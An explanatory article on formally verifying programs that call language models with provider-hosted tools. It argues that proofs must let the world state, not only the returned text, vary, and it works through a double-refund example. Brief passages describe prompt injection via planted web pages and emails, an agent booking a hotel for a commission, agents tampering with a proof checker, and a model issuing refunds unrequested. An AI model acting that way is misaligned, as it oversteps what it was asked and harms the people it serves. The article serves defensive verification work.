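# Provider-hosted tools and the side effects of a language model call: why a proof must let the world state change as well as the returned text

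## What is a hosted tool, and what does it mean to treat a model call as arbitrary?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Most programs that use one send a prompt over the network to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its servers and sends back a response. Each such exchange is an API call (an application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs). The ordinary program on the customer's side, which composes the prompt and acts on the response, is the scaffold. It can be a large customer-service system or a thirty-line script.

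Providers let developers attach tools to a model call because text alone changes little. The model can use these tools to search the web, run code or send a message while it works on a prompt. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program never does some specified wrong thing, whatever its inputs. Several research groups now attempt such proofs for scaffolds, which may move money or delete files based on text that nobody can predict. Whether such a proof holds for the real system depends a good deal on who runs the tools and when.

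### Who runs the tool

Suppose an online shop has a scaffold that answers customers, and a customer asks it to add toner pads to her cart. The shop can give the model an add-to-cart tool in two ways.

One way is a client-run tool, which the model can only request. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps: the application sends a prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes its own code with the input from that call, sends a second request containing the output, and receives a final response or further tool calls. The model contributes only structured text with a tool's name and some arguments. The scaffold's code reads that text and can check the arguments, refer the request to a member of staff, or drop it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A client-run tool can still perform a serious operation. OpenAI's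 examples include issuing a refund for a lost order, but no refund goes out until the scaffold executes its own code.

The other way is a hosted tool, which the provider, or a remote server that the provider contacts, runs during the API call. The scaffold enables the tool in its request and then waits. In Anthropic's web search, for example, the model issues a query, Anthropic's servers run it and return the results to the model, and the model either searches again or writes its answer. A single request can trigger several searches or code executions before any response reaches the application. This server-side loop is much the same as the one a scaffold runs for client-run tools, except that the provider runs it.

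The remote servers usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that a model's host uses to discover and call tools on another machine. According to OpenAI, when the model calls an MCP tool, the API itself contacts the remote server and adds the server's output to the model's context, and this can happen several times within one API request.

| Step | Client-run tool | Hosted tool |
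|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold sends the prompt and a list of tools | The scaffold sends the prompt and a list of tools |
| 2 | The model emits a tool call, and the provider returns it to the scaffold | The model emits a tool call, which stays on the provider's side |
| 3 | The scaffold's code decides whether to run the tool, and runs it | The provider runs the tool, or has a remote server run it |
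| 4 | The scaffold sends the result in a second API call | The provider feeds the result to the model, and steps 2 to 4 may repeat |
| 5 | The provider returns the final text | The provider returns the final text, with entries for the tool calls |
| API calls | At least two | Usually one |

The toner pad example comes from OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), which announced remote MCP support. It includes a short program that names a skincare shop's MCP server and passes along the sentence "Add the Blemish Toner Pads to my cart". The reply printed below the program reports that the pads are in the cart and directs the user to the checkout, although the program itself contains no code for changing a cart. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* has the model look up the morning's football headlines and text a summary to someone's phone, also in one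 call. OpenAI presents bypassing the developer's backend as the main benefit, since it reduces delay and leaves the developer with less integration code to write. But the backend was also where the scaffold's code ran between a request and the resulting action. An approval step can restore some of that separation. By default, OpenAI's API now pauses for the developer's approval before it shares data with a remote server, but a single setting turns the pause off.

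A tool's name does not show whether it is hosted or client-run. Anthropic defines a shell tool and a text-editing tool, but the customer's application runs both. OpenAI's shell tool can run in a hosted container or on the developer's own machine. In a request, hosted and client-run tools are in the same list.

Not every hosted tool finishes inside the call that started it. Anthropic's loop has an iteration limit, and when a turn reaches it, the API returns the turn marked as paused for the scaffold to send again. If the model calls a hosted tool and a client-run tool together, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the API lets the scaffold run its own tool first and runs the hosted tool at the start of the next request. A response can therefore list a hosted call that has not happened yet.

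Client-run tools, which customers define and execute themselves, are still the most common kind. Anthropic says they account for the vast majority of its tool traffic. Ways of reasoning about model calls that developed around these tools therefore fit the common case.

### A call that may return anything

Verification starts from a claim about the program. The smallest such claim is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever execution reaches a given line, such as `assert(balance >= 0)`. A safety property is broader and rules out some bad event in every possible run. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent booking a family's holiday, whose commitments must never exceed 2,000 euros. The contract also has a goal of three nights booked and a visa granted. This goal is not a safety property, because an agent that does nothing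 keeps to the budget but never reaches the goal. Verification tools often reduce a safety property to a single line that the program must never reach. In SV-COMP, a competition for software verifiers, a program breaks its property if it can reach a call to a function named `reach_error`, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes.

Most programs take in values that nobody knows in advance, such as sensor readings or user input. Verifiers represent these with a statement called havoc, which gives a variable an arbitrary value. Donaldson's lecture slides, *Static Program Verification (ctd.)*, give the example of a program that sets `x` to 5, applies `havoc x`, and then asserts `x == 5`. The assertion may fail. Asserting `x != 5` instead may also fail, because after the havoc the proof can assume nothing about `x`. No computer executes a havoc, since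 the statement exists only for analysis. Leino's *This is Boogie 2* describes a program in the verification language Boogie as specifying a set of execution traces. In those terms, the example's set contains one trace for each value `x` might take.

An unknown value of this sort makes a program nondeterministic, meaning that the program text alone does not determine what happens next. *A Taxonomy of Predicate Transformer Monads for Specifying Monadic Programs* (2026) gives the usual names for two ways to judge such a program. Under a demonic reading every execution must satisfy the specification, while under an angelic reading at least one must. Safety proofs use the demonic reading, and *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), an exchange format for verification tasks, uses it for all nondeterministic choices, as if an opponent picked each value. The program `havoc x; assert(x != 5)` is therefore incorrect,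 although for a 32-bit integer all but one of about 4.3 billion values would pass and random testing would very likely never find the failure.

For a language model, this means writing `havoc s` where the scaffold calls the model and stores the reply in `s`. The proof must then hold whether the reply is a sensible answer, a refusal, gibberish, or text composed under instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, calls the model an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle" and does not try to describe its internals. He reasons that existing analysers can work out every effect a script might have from its source code, but a model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and the state of the sampling process, which no analyser built for programming languages can analyse.

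Some researchers verify properties of the model itself. *BEAVER* (2025) works from the model's raw probabilities for each next token and measures its computation in forward passes (runs of the network). Someone who builds a scaffold around a model rented over an API seldom has access to all of those probabilities, and they would not help much with proving a safety property. The usual final layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so hardly any string is strictly impossible unless the provider cuts off the unlikely tokens. This makes it more reasonable than it first sounds to assume that the model can return any string at all. A proof that assumes nothing about the model also stays valid when the provider replaces one version with another.

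Ciliberto and colleagues show why the hostile reading is useful. In their sample session, the travel agent tries to book an unrated hotel because the hotel pays a commission, and later tries to send the family's passport to an address from a planted email. A gatekeeping program called the Airlock requires each tool call to come with a machine-checked proof that the contract will still hold. It rejects both calls because no such proof exists, so it doesn't need to detect the commission or recognise that the email was planted.

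An abstraction, a simplified stand-in for part of a program, is sound if it includes every behaviour of the original, so that any safety property proved of the abstraction also holds for the original. Replacing `x = 5` with `havoc x` is sound because whatever holds for every `x` holds for 5. But a property can fail in a sound abstraction and still hold in the original. Donaldson gives the example of a short function that computes a value `t` in one of two ways and then sets `x` either to zero or to an input already known not to be negative. If he havocs `t`, the assertion `x >= 0` can still be proved, since neither outcome can make `x` negative. If he havocs `x` instead, the assertion fails in the abstract program even though it holds in the original. Such a false alarm is a nuisance but harmless. Leaving out a real behaviour is dangerous, because a proof about the abstraction may then not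 hold for the original. Donaldson's rule for replacing a statement is therefore to havoc every variable the statement might modify, since an abstraction that holds one of them fixed no longer covers all the real behaviours.

### A scaffold that checks before it acts

For example, the recipe works for a scaffold that asks a model how much to refund on a complaint, attaches no tools to the call, and must never pay out more than 50 euros per complaint.

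```
s := call_model(complaint)       // no tools attached
n := parse_whole_number(s)       // "none" if s is anything else
if n != none and 0 <= n <= 50:
    assert(n <= 50)
    refund(order, n)
else:
    refer_to_staff(order)
```

To verify it, replace the first line with `havoc s`. Any string either parses to a whole number between 0 and 50 or it does not. If it does, the assertion holds. If it does not, the scaffold issues no refund. Those two cases cover every string there is, so the property holds for every model and every complaint, including a complaint written to trick the model. The abstraction is sound because a call without tools really does nothing here except return a string. (The provider may log the exchange and will certainly bill for it, but the property concerns neither.)

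The proof does not establish whether the customer deserved the money, and a model influenced by an attacker could still award 50 euros to everyone who writes in.

Larger systems work on the same principle. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes AutoRocq, which has a language model write proofs about software. The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant, a small trusted program, accepts only derivations that follow its formal rules. In one comparison, AutoRocq proved 44.29% of the lemmas, while a competing system using the same model, GPT-4.1, proved 11.43%. The weaker system leaves more lemmas unproved, but it does not produce false theorems, because the kernel rejects bad proofs.

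*OEIS Open* (2026), a test of whether models can prove open mathematical conjectures, is more instructive because its agents have tools. They work in a container with shell access to their own copy of the Lean proof assistant, and could tamper with its libraries or even with the statement they are supposed to prove. The designers made such tampering harmless by letting only the text of the submitted proof leave the container, so that text is the only effect that matters. A second container with a clean copy of Lean compiles the proof, and an independent checker designed for possibly hostile submissions checks it. The result still depends on trusting Lean's kernel, the checker and the isolation between the containers.

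Most formal treatments assume that a model call returns text and changes nothing else. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) describes SV-COMP's stand-in functions for unknown values as returning anything of the right type with "no side effects". In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) model receiving a response as sampling text and appending it to the conversation. Metere requires the runtime to intercept every tool call before it takes effect, and Ciliberto and colleagues require that the agent have no channel to the world except the tools they guard. A scaffold whose tools all run on the client can meet such conditions, since every request passes through its own code.

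The refund scaffold needs them as soon as the shop wants to limit the total it pays out in a day. That total is stored in a payment system, so it is part of the world state. The world state is everything outside the scaffold's own variables that the scaffold or anyone else may later read, including files, accounts, databases, and messages. Writing `havoc s` for the model call lets the text be anything but leaves the world state unchanged. We call this the return-only abstraction. Can a call with hosted tools attached change anything besides the returned text?

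## Which hosted tools do providers run, and what can each one change?

How much a model call can change beyond the text it returns depends on the hosted tool it uses. A web search changes almost nothing. A code-execution tool writes files that a later call may read, and a remote calendar server may let the model delete every event in a calendar. Anyone who includes such a tool in a proof has to know where it runs, what it can write, who else can read or alter the result, and how long that result lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic document these points in some detail, and a few cloud companies now run similar tools on their own machines.

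### Web search and fetch

Besides web search, providers host a fetch tool, which takes a web address and returns the full text of the page or PDF there. Neither tool has a command for writing anything, so a thousand searches leave a shop's order database unchanged. Of all the hosted tools, these two come closest to fitting the return-only abstraction.

Fetching a page sends a request to somebody else's web server, which will usually log the visit. By convention, retrieving a page should change nothing, but no mechanism enforces this, and some unsubscribe and confirmation links take effect as soon as a program opens them. A search query or page address can also leak private information to outsiders, though whether a leak counts as a change of state is a separate question.

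Even a search tool that writes nothing can cause harm through the text it returns when the request includes other tools. For example, a hostile sentence on a web page can lead the model to misuse a calendar tool in the same request.

Both of Anthropic's web tools have used code execution since their versions dated 9 February 2026. The model writes a short program that filters the search results so that only the relevant parts enter its context. The program runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the API sets up the container automatically, and the developer does not list code execution in the request. Microsoft began offering the web tools for Claude models hosted on Azure in August, and its *From single call to agents* (2026) adds that the search itself then runs from inside the code-execution tool. Someone who audits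 a scaffold by reading its list of tools would see a web search and overlook the container. Developers can change one setting to restore plain searches that don't use the container.

### Code execution

Developers can also attach code execution as a separate tool. The provider then runs the model's commands in a container on its own servers.

In an example from Anthropic, the scaffold first asks the model to save a random number in `/tmp/number.txt`, and the response includes an identifier for the container. The scaffold then sends a second request with that identifier and asks for the square of the number. The second prompt doesn't contain the number and the scaffold never stored it, so the right answer depends on the file, which is on Anthropic's servers and is part of the world state. If the scaffold leaves out the identifier, Anthropic starts a new container and the model doesn't find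 the file.

OpenAI can reuse a container even when the request contains no identifier. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes an automatic mode, in which the API creates a container or reuses an active one from an earlier call in the conversation, and an explicit mode, in which the developer creates the container first and names it. Two requests with identical automatic settings can therefore start from different files. A verifier can tell whether an Anthropic scaffold reuses containers by looking for the identifier in its code. With OpenAI's automatic mode, the verifier also has to know what the conversation contains.

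OpenAI's Code Interpreter runs only Python. The hosted version of OpenAI's Shell gives the model a full command line, so it can also start a web server or run a Java program.

| | Anthropic code execution | OpenAI Code Interpreter | OpenAI hosted shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | Bash commands, Python, file edits | Python | Shell commands and six preinstalled languages |
| Which container | A new one, unless the scaffold passes an identifier | A new one, an active one from the conversation, or a named one | An automatic one or a named one |
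| When it ends | 30 days after creation | After 20 minutes without use | After a period without use (20 minutes in OpenAI's example), or on deletion |
| Outbound network | None | Off by default | Off by default; the customer can open chosen domains |

Anthropic saves a container's state after about five minutes of inactivity, and a request with the right identifier can restore it at any point in the 30 days. The `expires_at` field in the response holds a shorter, rolling value rather than the 30-day limit, so a scaffold would be wrong to assume that a customer's data had gone once that time passed. OpenAI permanently discards the data when a container expires. However, any operation on the container, even looking it up, restarts the 20-minute timer, so a monitoring script that checks it every 15 minutes would prevent it from expiring.

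Other programs can also reach these files. Anthropic ties each container to a workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, so another program in the same workspace could presumably use the container if it had the identifier. OpenAI offers container operations that let a program list, download, add or delete files without involving a model, even in containers that the automatic mode created. A file that the model wrote in one call may therefore be different by the next call, although neither the model nor the scaffold has touched it. Verification researchers use the term interference for changes that another party makes to shared state while a program is running.

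For each Bash command, Anthropic creates an empty output directory and copies the files at its top level out of the container into the Files API, a store from which the scaffold can download them. Other files stay in the container, where later commands can still access them. When someone downloads a picture, video or audio file in a supported format, Anthropic embeds a signed label that names Anthropic as the issuer. The label changes the file's size and checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents to detect changes), so a scaffold that compared the downloaded file's checksum with one computed inside the container would wrongly report tampering.

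Anthropic's tool can preserve files between requests that use the same container. Since the version dated 20 January 2026, it also preserves the values of Python variables on models that can call tools from inside the container.

Whether code in a container can change anything outside it depends largely on network access. Anthropic's container has none, so code inside it cannot open its own connections, though it can still call other tools in the same request, such as web search. OpenAI's containers also start without outbound access, but customers can enable it. An administrator approves a list of domains for the organisation, and each request then lists the ones its container can reach. OpenAI's example allows GitHub and the two sites used to install Python packages, and the model uses them to install two packages and summarise some release pages.

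A site on the list may require a login. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that OpenAI routes all outbound traffic through a proxy, which inserts the real key for approved destinations, while the model receives only a placeholder. This makes the key harder to steal, but the model can still do whatever the key allows. If the key permits deleting records at the destination, a command in the container can delete them, and they stay deleted after the container expires. With such a key, the code tool can do as much as a remote server built for taking actions. Xu and colleagues also explain that the API can run several of the model's commands at once in separate sessions, so the order of their effects may vary even within a single call.

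The company that trained a model may not be the one that runs the code the model writes. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists the tool as available on Anthropic's own API, its platform on Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft Foundry, but not on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, so moving a scaffold from one cloud to another can remove the tool. Oracle's cloud accepts requests in OpenAI's format but runs the containers itself, and the example in Oracle's *Code Interpreter* uses a model from xAI. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, also accepts OpenAI's format for its own hosted shell. A verifier therefore can't tell from a request's format which company's rules on container lifetime and network access apply, and has to check the address the scaffold sends the request to.

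### Remote MCP servers and connectors

With a remote MCP server, the provider only passes the call to a tool running on a third party's or the customer's machine. The tool can make any change that its operator programmed and the scaffold's access token permits. The provider also doesn't limit how long the effect lasts. If the model deletes a meeting from a shared calendar, the meeting is gone for everyone who uses that calendar and for every later call that reads it.

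OpenAI warns that these servers can let models "take action" in outside services, and that it has not verified them. At the feature's launch, OpenAI listed servers from PayPal, Stripe and Square, which handle payments, and from Twilio, which sends text messages. The examples in Anthropic's *MCP connector* use a calendar server with tools named `search_events`, `create_event`, `delete_all_events` and `share_calendar_publicly`. The model can use all of a server's tools unless the developer switches some off. A request that names the calendar server, for example to look up a meeting, therefore also lets the model delete every event or make the calendar public.

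Microsoft gives the example of an IT support agent for a manufacturer. The agent can use every tool on a server for the ticketing system ServiceNow except the three that delete incidents, close them in bulk and modify service-level agreements. Its instructions prohibit making a change with the remaining tools "without stating what you are about to do". Because the API runs these tools, the model can write the announcement and make the change within the same call, and the scaffold may receive the announcement and the result together.

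Anthropic notes that a server can also change its tools at any time, including after the developer has reviewed them. In September 2026 it added a beta feature for fixing the list of tools in advance. The fixed list holds each tool's name, description and input format, but the operator can still change the code behind the name, and OpenAI warns that servers may update their behaviour unexpectedly. So even if a verifier has checked what `create_event` does today, it may do something different later.

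OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel connects to a remote server behind a company's firewall without exposing it to the public internet, so a hosted call can change an internal database that outsiders cannot reach. Anthropic's connector for the Messages API, its basic interface for model calls, requires the server to have a publicly reachable address.

OpenAI's older connectors are much more limited. They are ready-made links to eight services: Dropbox, Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, SharePoint, Outlook Mail and Outlook Calendar. The tools that OpenAI lists for them only search, list or fetch, so none sends an email or moves a meeting. A proof about the state of a mailbox can therefore treat the Gmail connector much like a web search.

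The access tokens allow more than the tools do. OpenAI's Gmail tools for reading messages require the `gmail.modify` permission, and most of its Google Calendar tools require `calendar.events`. Both permissions include write access. OpenAI's choice of tools therefore keeps the model from changing the mailbox. If the developer gave the same token to a remote server with a tool for sending mail, Google would accept the message.

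This matters more since OpenAI deprecated `connector_id`, the setting that selects a connector, for models released after 1 September 2026. Existing models keep their connectors, so OpenAI uses the older GPT-5.2 in its examples. Developers of scaffolds for newer models should connect to a remote server or use the tunnel instead. An upgrade that seems to change only the model's name can therefore replace a list of reading tools with a server that also writes. Any proof that relied on the old list must be redone for the new server's tools.

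### Memory and other stores

"Memory" refers to several things in Anthropic's products, and only some of them are hosted. The memory tool in the Messages API is client-run. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model asks to view, create, edit, rename or delete files under `/memories`, and the application carries out each request on storage it controls.

A verifier can still miss these changes. Anthropic's Python library includes a ready-made handler that keeps the memory files in a local folder, and a "tool runner" that repeats the exchange with the model until the task is finished. The scaffold's author writes one line, `runner.until_done()`, and while it runs, the library may make several API calls and write to the disk between them. Someone who treated that line as the model call and replaced it with a havoc of the returned text would miss all of those writes, just as with a hosted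 tool. This is easy to fix here, because the handler's code is on the customer's machine and a verifier can include it in the program.

Hosted memory is part of Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent session as well as the model. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that belongs to a workspace. When a developer attaches a store to a session, it appears as a directory that the agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. An attached store is writable unless the developer asks for read-only access.

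Several agents can use one store at the same time, and Anthropic promises in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* that they will not overwrite each other's work. An agent can still open a note that another agent wrote a minute ago. Anthropic logs the changes and lets developers return to an earlier version, so a bad write, unlike a sent email, can be reversed. But once the store is deleted, nobody can retrieve it or any of its versions, according to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*.

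The Claude apps for consumers and office workers have their own memory feature, which is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for those apps. It is separate from the API, so a scaffold's author can ignore it.

The provider can also store the conversation. In the usual form of Anthropic's API, the scaffold keeps the messages and sends all of them each time, so the conversation is one of the scaffold's variables. With message threads, a beta feature described in Anthropic's *Release notes* for developers, the API keeps the conversation on the server and the scaffold sends only what is new. OpenAI has a similar option, where a request gives the identifier of the previous response and the API supplies the earlier context. A proof about a scaffold that uses either feature cannot assume that the program composed the whole prompt, since part of it comes from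 the provider's storage. Prompt caching, which keeps a processed prompt for a few minutes or an hour, affects the price and speed of a call and is harmless for most safety properties.

Developers can also upload documents in advance. With Anthropic's Files API, a program can upload a dataset once and refer to it in many conversations, and the code-execution tool saves its output files to the same place. OpenAI's file search retrieves passages from vector stores, which are indexes for finding text by similarity of meaning, and gives those passages to the model. The developer fills the indexes through separate requests, so a model with no other tool cannot alter them.

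| Store | What a model call can write | How a later call reaches it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic memory store | Text documents, unless read-only | A new session attaches the store | Across sessions, until someone deletes it |
| Anthropic Files API | Output files from code execution | By file identifier | Across conversations |
| Anthropic message thread | The conversation | By continuing the thread | Expires 5 minutes after the last request; Anthropic deletes it within an hour of last use |
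| OpenAI stored response | The response, including data sent to MCP servers | By the previous response's identifier | 30 days for the logged MCP data, unless the customer has zero data retention |
| OpenAI vector store | Nothing, through file search | By searching it | Beyond the call; OpenAI charges for storage by the day |

OpenAI also stores "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that a developer can load into a shell container. A request can specify a skill's latest version instead of a numbered one. If a colleague uploads a new version between two calls, the model may run different scripts in the second call even though the scaffold has not changed. Such a call depends on world state that it doesn't write, so a proof must also allow for changes to that state.

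### How the tools arrived

These features are recent, and most have grown since their release. OpenAI launched its Responses API in March 2025 with web search and file search. On 21 May, it added support for remote MCP servers, Code Interpreter and a background mode for long tasks. The next day, Anthropic, which already had web search, announced code execution, its MCP connector and the Files API, all in beta. Its example was a project-management agent that assigns work to people in Asana, so writing to other companies' systems was an intended use from the start. Anthropic launched its web fetch tool on 10 September 2025, according to its *Release Notes*.

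Anthropic's code tool supported only Python when it launched in May 2025. The version dated 25 August 2025 supports shell commands and file editing, and in early 2026 Anthropic added persistent variables and the automatic containers behind web search. Xu and colleagues described OpenAI's shell containers on 11 March 2026. On 19 May, Anthropic announced tunnels to private MCP servers for Managed Agents. Microsoft added the web tools and the MCP connector to Azure-hosted Claude models on 17 August, and OpenAI's cut-off for connectors came two weeks later. The notes on message threads are dated 2 November 2026.

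## Why is it unsound to let only the returned text vary?

If a request includes a payments connector, the model can issue a refund while it drafts a letter. A verifier that lets only the returned text vary will miss the refund, and can approve a program that refunds a customer twice.

### A model call as a relation

A model call is better described as a relation than as a mathematical function, because a function has exactly one output for each input and the same prompt can produce different texts. A relation is a set of pairs, each joining a starting point to one of its possible outcomes. For a model call, the starting point is the prompt `p` together with the world state `w` when the scaffold sends the request. The outcome is the returned text `t` together with the world state `w'` when the response arrives.

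The starting point includes the world state `w` because the model may read a web page or a stored file before it answers. The outcome includes the world state `w'` because hosted tools can change that state. OpenAI says the model may call the tools in a request "while generating a response", so their effects usually occur between `w` and `w'`.

Let `C` be the relation for the real call. Nobody can write `C` down, since it depends on the model's weights and on the code of every remote server in the request. A proof can use a simpler relation instead, which is sound if it contains every pair in `C`. The two abstractions look like this:

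- The return-only abstraction contains `((p, w), (t, w))` for every prompt, world state and text.
- The world-havoc abstraction contains `((p, w), (t, w'))` for every prompt, text and pair of world states.

The world-havoc abstraction contains every possible pair, so it contains `C` whatever tools the request includes. The return-only abstraction contains `C` only if the call never changes the world.

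If an abstraction omits one real outcome, such as the call returning a letter and the customer having received 100 euros, the verifier will prove that this outcome never happens, even though the real call can produce it. A single missing outcome therefore makes an abstraction unsound in general, but the abstraction may still be good enough for a particular program and property.

The relation compares only the start and end of a call. If the model makes a calendar public and then private again, `w` and `w'` may contain the same calendar setting even though strangers could read the calendar for a minute. Expressing the property that the calendar is never public would require a world state that includes a history of changes. A running total of refunds already keeps the history that matters here.

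### Working backwards from an assertion

A verifier cannot try every text and every world state one by one. A standard method is to start at the assertion and work backwards through the program, finding what must have been true just before each statement. This is called the statement's weakest precondition. The University of Washington's *Semantics of statements*, following the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, defines it as the weakest condition that must hold beforehand for the statement to terminate with a desired condition `Q` true. "Weakest" means least demanding, so the condition rules out no starting state unnecessarily.

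Leino's *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software* uses a version that does not require termination. Every possible execution must avoid errors, and if it ends, it must end with `Q` true. This version suits safety properties of scaffolds because a model call may hang. Under Dijkstra's definition, which requires termination, a program that makes a model call could not pass until somebody proved that the provider always answers.

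Leino gives a rule for each kind of statement:

| Statement | What must hold before it, so that `Q` holds after it |
|---|---|
| `x := E` | `Q`, with `E` written in place of `x` |
| `havoc x` | `Q` for every value of `x` |
| `assert E` | Both `E` and `Q` |
| `S; T` | Whatever `S` needs in order to establish what `T` needs |
| `if E then S else T` | What `S` needs if `E` is true, and what `T` needs if `E` is false |

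For example, if `x <= 10` must hold after `x := x + 3`, then `x + 3 <= 10` must hold before it, which means `x <= 7`. For model calls, it matters that a havoc of `x` makes no difference when `Q` does not mention `x`, because "`Q` for every value of `x`" is then the same condition as `Q`.

### A scaffold that refunds twice

A shop allows a goodwill refund of at most 100 euros per order. Its scaffold checks that the customer has received no refund so far, calls a model to draft a reply to the complaint, and then issues the refund. The variable `refunded` stands for the total refunded in the payment company's records, so it is part of the world state. The order cost 250 euros, so two refunds of 100 euros would not exceed the price.

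```
if refunded == 0:
    s := call_model(complaint)    // payments connector attached
    refund(100)                   // refunded := refunded + 100
    assert(refunded <= 100)
    send(s)
```

The assertion requires `refunded <= 100`. The refund adds 100, so the condition just before it is `refunded + 100 <= 100`, or `refunded <= 0`. So when the model call returns, the customer must still have received nothing.

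Under the return-only abstraction, the model call is `havoc s`. The condition required before it is that `refunded <= 0` for every `s`, which is the same as `refunded <= 0` because `s` does not occur in it. The `if` statement guarantees this condition, since the program makes the call only when the total equals 0. If the total is anything else, the program does nothing. The weakest precondition of the whole program is therefore `true`, so the verifier accepts the program from every starting state.

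Under the world-havoc abstraction, the call becomes `havoc s, refunded`. The condition that must hold before the call is now "`refunded <= 0` for every `s` and every `refunded`". This is false because `refunded` could be 100.

| Point in the program | Return-only | World-havoc |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assertion | `refunded <= 100` | `refunded <= 100` |
| Before `refund(100)` | `refunded <= 0` | `refunded <= 0` |
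| Before the model call | `refunded <= 0` | `false` |
| Before the `if` | `true` | `refunded != 0` |

With the world-havoc abstraction, the verifier rejects the program because the proof succeeds only for starting states in which `refunded` is not zero. In those states, the scaffold never calls the model or pays anything.

Suppose the customer asks for 100 euros back. The model refunds 100 euros through the connector and returns a polite letter. The scaffold then issues its own refund, so the total reaches 200 euros and the assertion fails. The scaffold's check was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by the time the scaffold relied on it. Moving the check after the model call fixes this problem, unless somebody else can issue a refund between the check and the payment.

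The world-havoc abstraction also includes absurd outcomes, such as a total of minus five euros. A verifier can exclude these with an `assume` statement, which discards every execution that does not meet a condition. Leino's example is `havoc x; assume 0 <= x`, which sets `x` to an arbitrary non-negative value. But even if the verifier assumes that the total is never negative and never falls during a call, the refund program still fails, because a rise from 0 to 100 satisfies both assumptions.

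Other failures may be false alarms. If the connector could only look up payments, the world-havoc abstraction would still reject this scaffold, even though the double refund could not happen. To tell a real failure from a false alarm, someone has to inspect the connector's tools.

### Would a payments connector do this?

The scaffold asked only for a letter, but a model may also act on the complaint. According to Anthropic, Claude calls a connected server's tools when a request matches what a tool can do, and the match can be implicit. In one of Anthropic's examples, the question "what's blocking the release?" leads the model to consult the project tracker Jira, which the user didn't name. A complaint that ends with a demand for 100 euros points to a refund tool at least as clearly. Developers can steer this behaviour with instructions, which may make the refund less likely, but that outcome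 is still in `C`.

Some connectors issue refunds. Workato's *Stripe Billing Operations* describes an MCP server for accounts at the payment company Stripe and lists full and partial refunds among its uses. Stripe also runs its own server, where the model creates refunds through a general tool named `stripe_api_write`. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* labels creating a refund "Human confirmation". When an agent acts with a user's credentials, Stripe can require that user to approve the refund in its web dashboard. In that case, the model's first attempt produces a link for a member of staff and doesn't move any money.

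The double refund can still happen after the approval. When the staff member clicks the button, Stripe gives the agent a token, and the agent has to retry the refund without confirmation. Suppose it does so during a later model call in the same scaffold. The check before that call finds a refund total of zero, the call refunds 100 euros, and the scaffold then refunds another 100. Stripe puts no such label on cancelling a subscription or voiding an invoice. Unless the account's own rules require a review, a scaffold that checks a subscription before the model call and relies on the result afterwards lacks even this safeguard.

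On OpenAI's API, the refund happens in a single call only if the developer has turned off the default approval step for the refund tool. Otherwise, it happens in the follow-up request that carries the approval.

Even without any confirmation, a model may only rarely issue an unrequested refund. If it did so once in 10,000 complaints, a test with 500 complaints would miss the problem about 95% of the time, but a shop with 50,000 complaints a year could expect about five double refunds. Metere mentions probabilistic methods that could give guarantees about the expected case, under assumptions about how the model picks its words. He regards them as additional reassurance, not a substitute for a worst-case proof.

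### Why arbitrary text is not pessimistic enough

With a hosted payments connector, an adversary can move money as well as choose every character of the reply, and `havoc s` covers only the reply. Metere considers letting an adversary choose the whole reply the strongest position available to a method that does not depend on the model's internals, but his design also intercepts every tool call.

If a proof lets only the returned text vary, that text can be "I have refunded your 100 euros", but the call can never issue a refund. The proof therefore covers only the case in which the statement is false.

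A sound abstraction may add behaviours to a program but never removes any. Donaldson contrasts it with an under-approximation, which only removes behaviours, so any bug found in it is also a bug in the real program. When the request includes tools that write, an abstraction that lets only the returned text vary does both. It adds texts that the model would never produce and removes changes that the model can make to the world. A proof may therefore succeed without accounting for a refund that the model could issue, or fail because of an impossible text.

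Donaldson also shows how badly a proof can go wrong when behaviours are missing. A function returns `c + 1`, and its postcondition is that the result differs from `c`. If the program stores the result in `c`, a careless summary of the call requires `c` to differ from `c`, which no execution can satisfy. With no executions left to check, the verifier accepts even `assert(false)`, which fails in every real run. The return-only abstraction is less extreme because it keeps the runs in which the model only writes a letter. But if a connector wrote an entry to the payment records in every call, the proof would cover no real run.

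In a verification language, an assumption about what stays the same usually takes the form of a frame condition, also called a modifies clause, which lists the state that a call may change. To reason about a call, Leino's encoding asserts the procedure's precondition, havocs its outputs and every variable in its modifies clause, and then assumes its postcondition. If the clause is empty, only the outputs vary. The return-only abstraction is therefore the same as this declaration:

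```
procedure call_model(prompt) returns (s);    // no modifies clause
```

Adding `modifies world` turns it into the world-havoc abstraction, so the two proofs of the refund scaffold differ by one line.

Programmers have good reason to keep modifies clauses short, because a shorter clause preserves more facts across a call. LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, gives the example of a program that sets `x` to 2, calls a procedure that adds 1 to `y`, and asserts that `x` is still 2. Without a modifies clause, the verifier havocs `x`, `y` and `z` at the call, and the assertion fails. Adding `modifies y` restores the proof. Leaving `world` out of a model call's clause is tempting for the same reason, since `modifies world` discards everything the scaffold had established about accounts and files.

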